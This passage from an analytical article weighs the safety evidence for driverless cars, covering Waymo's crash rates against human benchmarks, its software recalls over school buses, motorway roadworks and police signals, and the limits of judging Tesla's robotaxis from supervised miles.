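| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, treating the benchmark as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

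The improvement varies with the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. They were in two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. But they were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. The Waymo may be either vehicle in such a crash, and its software can do less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

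The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers less driving, at 56.7 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched the benchmark by vehicle type, road type and location. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they too found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

The studies are not independent, because Waymo's own staff wrote them, including Trent Victor, who led the Gothenburg experiment on supervised drivers. But Waymo publishes its mileage and the list of crashes, which it must report to NHTSA, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human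 drivers. Waymo's evidence is much better than Tesla's figures for FSD, which no outsider can check in the same way.

A more serious limitation is that the human benchmark covers surface streets but not motorways, where Waymo has had some of its worst trouble. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also has no data on how human mileage varies through the day, so it cannot adjust for the higher crash rate late at night. If its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison is biased against Waymo.

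The injury benchmark also depends on an estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The serious-injury figure leaves out crashes for which Waymo could not get a police report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would double Waymo's count, though the reduction would still be about 90%.

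Some critics want a tougher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. Even if leaving out impaired drivers halved the benchmark for serious injuries, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% below that. The age of the cars seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than people in the newest cars.

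The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong, but 271 million miles is barely enough to draw any conclusions about deaths. The evidence also compares Waymo's cars with people driving themselves, not with supervised cars. Tesla uses a different definition of a crash and a different comparison group to calculate its reductions for FSD, so the two companies' percentages are not directly comparable.

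In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared the crash rates of supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco. They found that test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Those safety drivers were professionals supervising cars still under development, so the result is limited evidence about owners. The driverless mileage was also small, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

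### One error in every car

Waymo has a low crash rate, but its software has still had errors. The company has recalled all or most of its fleet several times since late 2025. These recalls are usually software updates that can be installed without taking the cars to a garage.

| Recall | Cars | The error | Events behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moves off while a school bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out | 12 traffic citations, no collisions |
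| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slows for a flooded lane on a faster road but may not stop | The Waymo on the flooded road in April |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Enters motorway roadworks at speed | 13 entries in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed motorway lanes | 11 entries, no collisions |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Disregards a police officer's signal to stop once the officer is out of sight | One collision |

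The school-bus error was the kind of regression that is hard to find before release. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and for a long time this caused no known problems. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the path. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

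The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and a corrected version reached every car between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA said that autumn that the fleet drove two million miles a week, which means it drove roughly 14 million miles before the correction began to arrive. Nobody was hurt, so the violations did not affect the crash statistics.

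Much of the evidence came from outside Waymo. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing cars, and the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. A supervising driver would at least have known what the car had done. Without one, the developer must search its own recordings for errors that cause no damage, or wait for someone else to complain.

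An update can reach every car in days without solving the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district reported five more violations in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. In the January incident in Austin, an agent gave a wrong answer, which better software alone would not have prevented.

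The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman criticises this in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* and points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars. That would have been a sensible use of supervision, since a driver who knows exactly which error to expect, and when, is much better able to catch it than one who must watch for any error.

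The motorway errors followed a similar course. In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving, made changes and resumed. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding another hazard, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo stopped motorway service again, updated the software in June and restarted on 25 June.

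Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports, citing the recall documents, that Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November but three more cars entered closed lanes on the 9th. On 11 November California banned Waymo from its motorways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, and the company also suspended motorway trips in other states. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy on 20 November. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo may test motorway driving outside California with human safety drivers, so it still needs supervisors to develop its software, even though it removed the driver because supervision works badly.

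The error with the police officer resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. In May 2026 a Waymo stopped correctly at an officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the software did not retain the instruction, which a human driver would have remembered. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

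An alert supervisor would probably have caught many of these errors, because school buses and rows of cones are easy to see, and removing the driver removes that protection. The cars in a fleet also share their errors, which changes the pattern of risk. If one person in a thousand misunderstands the rule about school buses, a city always has a few dangerous drivers. A bad software update makes every car in the fleet dangerous at once, until another update fixes them all. The average risk may be lower than for human drivers, but the developer has to notice a bad update quickly.

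### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla is instead trying to develop a driverless car from a system that drivers supervise. Its customers have driven billions of miles with that system, FSD, and the company now runs taxis with nobody supervising them. These taxis test whether a good supervised record shows that the software is ready to drive alone.

The simple model gives a reason for doubt. A supervised fleet's crash rate measures *e* × *m*, but a driverless car's safety depends on *e* alone. Suppose a supervised fleet has one serious crash every 2 million miles. If drivers miss 2% of the software's dangerous errors, the software makes one such error every 40,000 miles. If they miss half, it makes one every million miles. The crash record fits both cases. For a given record, the better the supervisors are at catching errors, the more dangerous the car is without them.

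A developer can estimate *e* more accurately by studying interventions. In its 2020 study, Waymo used simulation to estimate what would have happened if its trained operators had not taken over, and counted the simulated collisions along with the real ones. Supervised miles can therefore be good evidence, provided the developer records each takeover in detail and its simulations are realistic. This method is harder to use with customers, who take over for many reasons, including impatience, and may tolerate behaviour that a test driver would report.

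Speeding is an example of such behaviour. A driver in a hurry may be content for the car to exceed the limit, and speeding doesn't appear in the crash count unless it leads to a crash. In September 2026 somebody petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's taxis for speeding in active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency opened a file on 9 October, covering four incidents and no crashes, injuries or deaths. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition. The evidence is thin, mostly videos from social media, and the agency has not found a defect.

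Tesla does not disclose how many taxis it operates. NHTSA estimates the fleet at about 1,000 cars, but Lambert thinks this may include cars that Tesla has registered but does not yet use. In June, volunteers who track the cars counted only a few dozen active in Austin, Dallas and Houston. On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, its purpose-built taxi.

The larger the active fleet, the sooner anyone can judge its safety. Waymo's cars each drive roughly 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, 1,000 Tesla taxis would cover 2 million miles in two weeks, enough to show an 80% reduction in injury crashes if there is one. Fifty taxis would need about nine months, and either fleet would need years to provide evidence about deaths. Tesla's billions of supervised miles cannot shorten that wait unless the company also shows how many of the software's errors its customers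 caught.
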